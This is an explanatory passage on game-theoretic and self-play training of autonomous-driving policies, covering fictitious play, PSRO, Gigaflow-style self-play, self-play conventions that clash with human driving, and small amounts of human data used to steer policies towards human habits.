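In the simplest scheme, a designer trains a policy against traffic with fixed behaviour, freezes it, trains a second policy against the first, and so on. Garzón and Spalanzani trained their level-k merging cars this way.

The ladder can cycle, as plans do in the racetrack game of left or right. If the first policy always attacks on the left, the second learns to block the left, the third attacks on the right, the fourth blocks the right, and the fifth attacks on the left again, with no lasting gain. The fourth policy has also lost the second's ability to stop an attack on the left. Researchers call this forgetting, and it happens because each policy trains only against the one before it.

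### Remembering old opponents

Fictitious play deals with both problems by responding to the average of all past opponents. In training, the computer keeps every frozen policy and draws one at random for each practice drive. In the earlier example, an unblocked pass succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the left and 40 per cent on the right. If seven of ten past blockers covered the left, an attacker gets past 24 per cent of the time on the left and 28 per cent on the right, so the new attacker goes right. If only six did, an attacker gets past 32 per cent of the time on the left and 24 per cent on the right, so the new attacker goes left. New blockers respond to the average of past attackers in the same way. The average attacker and the average blocker approach the equilibrium, in which the blocker covers the left two times in three.

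Fictitious play suits competitive games better than merges. At the crossing where each driver can go or yield, going is the best response if the other driver has gone in fewer than 2 of every 13 past rounds. If both drivers start by yielding and update simultaneously, their records stay identical, so they always make the same choice and neither ever lets the other through. Their average choices converge to the mixed equilibrium, but in the long run they crash in 2 of every 13 rounds and both wait in the other 11.

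Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture of old policies more deliberately. The computer repeats these steps:

1. It simulates every combination of the stored policies and enters the results in a payoff table.
2. It solves the table, often for a Nash equilibrium, to find how often each driver should use each stored policy.
3. It trains a new policy for each driver against the others' mixture.
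4. It adds the new policies to the store and returns to step 1.

If both racers start with only "left" in the store, the first round adds an attack on the right and the second adds a block on the right. Solving the table then gives the equilibrium mixture exactly, whereas fictitious play only approaches it. The computer can stop when every driver's regret, here the most that driver could gain by switching to any other policy, is small. Old policies stay in the store, so a new policy's weakness against an early opponent will appear in the next table. But at a crossing the table has several equilibria, so in step 2 the computer has to choose which car goes first.

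The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each round needs a separate training run for each driver, and four drivers with ten stored policies each give 10,000 combinations to simulate. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the training by recording one set of games under the current mixture and training every player on it. A new policy may do things that the recording does not cover, so their best version adds deliberate variations while recording. That version came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with a fraction of the samples. They tested on standard benchmarks, such as a simplified poker game, but not on traffic.

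In self-play, every car in the simulation runs the same network, which learns from all of them at once, so there is no need to store opponents. *TerraZero* (2026), whose self-play policy outscored BIBeR on interPlan, describes this as an automatic curriculum, since the traffic gets better as the policy does. Using one network for every car also takes much less compute than PSRO.

Self-play resembles simultaneous updating with many small steps. Small steps avoid the large swings of full best responses, but training may still not converge. On the racetrack, for example, the two sides can circle around the right mixture of strategies. A policy can also lose the ability to handle opponents that no longer appear, so some designers keep earlier versions of it in the training traffic.

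### Rounds of response inside a network

Training can also include best-response rounds over ordinary plans. Chen and colleagues use such rounds to fit a network to human driving. Their weighted potential never rises when drivers update in turn. They call the method deep fictitious play, although each driver responds to the others' latest plans rather than to an average of past ones.

The network receives a map, one second of every vehicle's recent motion and each vehicle's target position. It proposes three seconds of acceleration and steering for each vehicle, along with a weight for how much each driver cares about safety. An optimiser then improves each vehicle's plan in turn while holding the others fixed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the resulting paths and the recorded ones.

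Chen and colleagues tested this on 4,707 scenes from two American junctions without traffic lights, using 70 per cent of the scenes for training. The table shows the average distance between predicted and recorded positions.

| Model | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for following the car in front | 4.63 m | 3.96 m |
| Plain imitation | 0.47 m | 0.58 m |
| Diffuser (no model of future interaction) | 0.27 m | 0.29 m |
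| GameFormer | 0.26 m | 0.27 m |
| Deep fictitious play | 0.25 m | 0.26 m |

The best-response rounds add little here. Diffuser, a planner that does not model how vehicles will affect each other, comes within 3 centimetres of the same accuracy. The errors are small partly because the models are given each vehicle's destination. Training hardly changed the weights that all drivers share for reaching the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety, which started at 1 and ended between 0.99 and 1.02. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the scaling of the costs, which had already balanced them. The individual safety weights varied more, and faster drivers tended to have lower ones. The study compares the models' paths with recordings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a car that drove this way.

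GameFormer builds the rounds into the network. Its decoder, which produces the paths, works in levels. The first level predicts a path for every road user, and each later level revises every path in light of the others' paths from the level before. This is simultaneous updating with a small, fixed number of rounds. However, each level is a set of learned connections trained mainly to reproduce human driving, and it does not minimise a cost function. A later level is therefore a best response only to the extent that the recorded drivers were responding to one another. A designer also cannot run the levels until the paths stop changing and conclude that they form an equilibrium.

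### Learning among copies

Self-play needs far more driving than any recording contains. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator that generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes under ten days. One network of six million parameters controls up to 150 road users at a time, from lorries to pedestrians. Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses it for collisions, leaving its lane, running red lights and harsh driving.

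The network was trained without human driving data, but its cars learned to handle crowded roundabouts and to take turns where two lanes become one. On nuPlan's validation scenes with reactive traffic it scored 93.8, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong hand-designed planner. On 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five.

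These results are good evidence of careful driving but weaker evidence of negotiation, because the other cars in both benchmarks use a formula to keep their distance. The paper's figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from traffic made up of copies of the policy. The simulated cars also receive other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that few sensors on a real car could supply this information.

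A policy can also score highly on nuPlan without self-play. *CaRL* (2025) describes one that reached 93.1 with a thousandth of Gigaflow's training samples. The paper calls self-play a complementary technique that could make a policy robust to varied traffic.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi EV, includes a more direct comparison. The company trained one policy that controlled a single car, in traffic that either replayed recordings or followed the distance-keeping formula. It trained others that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The table shows the policies' nuPlan scores on three sets of scenes with reactive traffic, and the mean over those sets in both reactive and replayed traffic.

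| Training | Validation scenes | Hard scenes | Random scenes | Mean of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained car in mixed traffic | 94.25 | 89.18 | 95.00 | 93.01 |
| Self-play, best of four versions | 93.92 | 88.96 | 95.63 | 93.11 |
| Self-play, lowest of four versions | 94.38 | 87.92 | 94.22 | 92.24 |

The best self-play version was ahead by 0.1 points, much less than the differences among the self-play versions. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the self-play policies trained for twice as many updates but in a quarter as many simulated worlds. Xiaomi EV says the gain was small because nuPlan's formula-driven cars do not reward natural interaction. That is plausible, and it fits the BIBeR results, in which modelling interaction helped mainly in contested lane changes among cars driven by learned models. The company chose self-play for the version it put on a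 small fleet of real cars because, it says, self-play exposes the policy to more natural interactions. It published a video of that version on a crowded city road but no comparison with a version trained without self-play.

### Conventions that only the copies share

A driving policy trained by self-play can drive very well among copies of itself but badly among people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the habits that self-play can produce "alien" conventions. In chess, a policy that beats its copies is likely to be strong against anyone, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving also requires coordination, and many sets of habits work equally well as long as everybody follows the same one.

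At the crossing, suppose the copies have learned to give way to the left, while people give way to the right. The copies never crash with each other, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5. When a copy meets a human on its right, neither gives way and they crash. When the human is on its left, both wait. With humans, the copy's average payoff falls to −5. Real drivers would often brake in time, so the example exaggerates the damage, but self-play can't reveal the problem because both conventions earn the same reward in training. Which one emerges depends on chance early on, much as the first guess determines the outcome of iterative best response. Unlike people, the policy has no focal points from outside the simulation to guide it.

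*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a study from Estonia, reports a mismatch of this kind. The researchers trained policies in the style of Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use them. They set up 63 encounters in which one copy of a policy approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The copies never collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines, only one outcome changed. The copies therefore had a reliable way of settling who went first that depended very little on the lines.

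This is partly because Sisask and colleagues deliberately left crossing these lines unpenalised in the reward. A car need not stop if the way is clear, and they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. Their networks were also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. In another simulator, CARLA, the policy relied on others to cooperate. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked and then neither moved, because the other car's software did not act to resolve the stand-off. Designers can write more of the highway code into the reward, but many merging habits, such as how long a gap to leave, are not in the code.

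### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use a small amount of human data to pull self-play towards human habits. They first train a network to imitate recorded drivers and freeze it. They then train a second network through self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, while minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

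Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\tau$ is the imitator. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's in the situations the policy encounters. Suppose the imitator would brake with probability 0.8 and otherwise hold speed. Before weighting, the term is 0.83 if the policy brakes with probability 0.2, but 0.03 if it brakes with probability 0.7.

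The policies were tested on 10,000 held-out scenes, both among copies of themselves and among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving. A collision counts as "at fault" if the tested car caused it.

| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| With 10 minutes of human data | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
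| With 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| With 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| With 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only, 52 days of data | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. They also became milder, with the share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles an hour falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent in the best version. But more runs ended off the road, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 per cent.

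Small amounts of human data may be enough because, when two conventions earn equal rewards, even a slight preference for the human one decides between them. But some of the improvement probably comes from slower driving. Self-play favors fast driving because later rewards count for less. The cars finished their trips in an average of 3.8 seconds without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. Slower cars have fewer serious crashes whatever convention they follow, and the study does not separate the two effects.

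The replayed drivers also never respond to the tested car, so the test favours policies that stay out of other drivers' way. On 200 especially interactive scenes, the at-fault rate of the policies trained with human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

Policies trained only against replayed humans had the lowest at-fault rate when driving among replayed humans, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when these policies drove among each other. Like a policy from the first step of iterative best response, they had learned to handle one fixed kind of traffic.

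Other designs use human data more heavily. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for actions that are likely under a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* criticises the need to maintain a second model and argues that imitation penalties tie a policy to recorded behaviour. The recordings may also contain the wrong conventions, since people seem to leave shorter gaps in front of automated cars than in front of one another.

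### Varied partners and varied rewards

A policy trained among many kinds of driver may cope with people even if it never learns their habits. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which half of the copies of a policy drive disruptively during training. The method runs the network five times with different parts switched off at random, and treats disagreement among the outputs as a sign that the policy is uncertain. The disruptive cars earn extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain than they were a moment before. Once the other cars have learned to handle one disruptive behaviour, it no longer earns the extra reward, so the disruptive cars have to find another. All the cars drive normally after training.

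Marvi and colleagues compared this with ordinary self-play, giving both 1.5 billion training steps on scenes from Waymo's recordings. Scores rose from 99.29 to 99.41 on Waymo scenes held back from training. On two sets of recordings not used in training, they rose from 97.97 to 99.12 (nuPlan) and from 78.03 to 82.39 (Argoverse 2), so the method seems to help most in unfamiliar places. The gain came mostly from reaching the destination more often. Collisions barely changed on nuPlan (9.53 against 9.61 per cent) and rose from 1.92 to 2.25 per cent on the Waymo scenes. The nuPlan scores are hard to reconcile with a collision rate of 9.53 per cent, because the score is meant to count only trips that reach their destination without a collision. Collisions must be defined differently in the two figures. The other vehicles in the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 tests again replayed recordings, so the gains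 there show robustness to unfamiliar scenes rather than agreement with human drivers.

Gigaflow varies its simulated drivers by giving each one random reward weights for collisions, lane-keeping, traffic lights and so on. Each driver knows only its own weights. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy therefore can't assume that another car will behave as it would. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this approach is laborious and brittle because it took nine individually tuned reward terms.

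Sisask and colleagues found that random weights do produce different drivers. About a tenth of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and these cars took part in 49 per cent of collisions. Varied rewards can also slow learning. When Marvi and colleagues added Gigaflow-style random weights to ordinary self-play, the score on the Waymo scenes fell from 99.29 to 94.70. But their training run was several hundred times shorter than Gigaflow's and varied only three weights, so the drop may mean only that learning takes longer with varied rewards.

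Random reward weights vary the penalties each driver receives for crashes and delays, but all the drivers share one network, which can apply the same rule about who goes first to both cautious and reckless drivers. The Tartu policy was also trained among drivers with random weights, and its cars on the main road still gave way to cars on the side road more than half the time.
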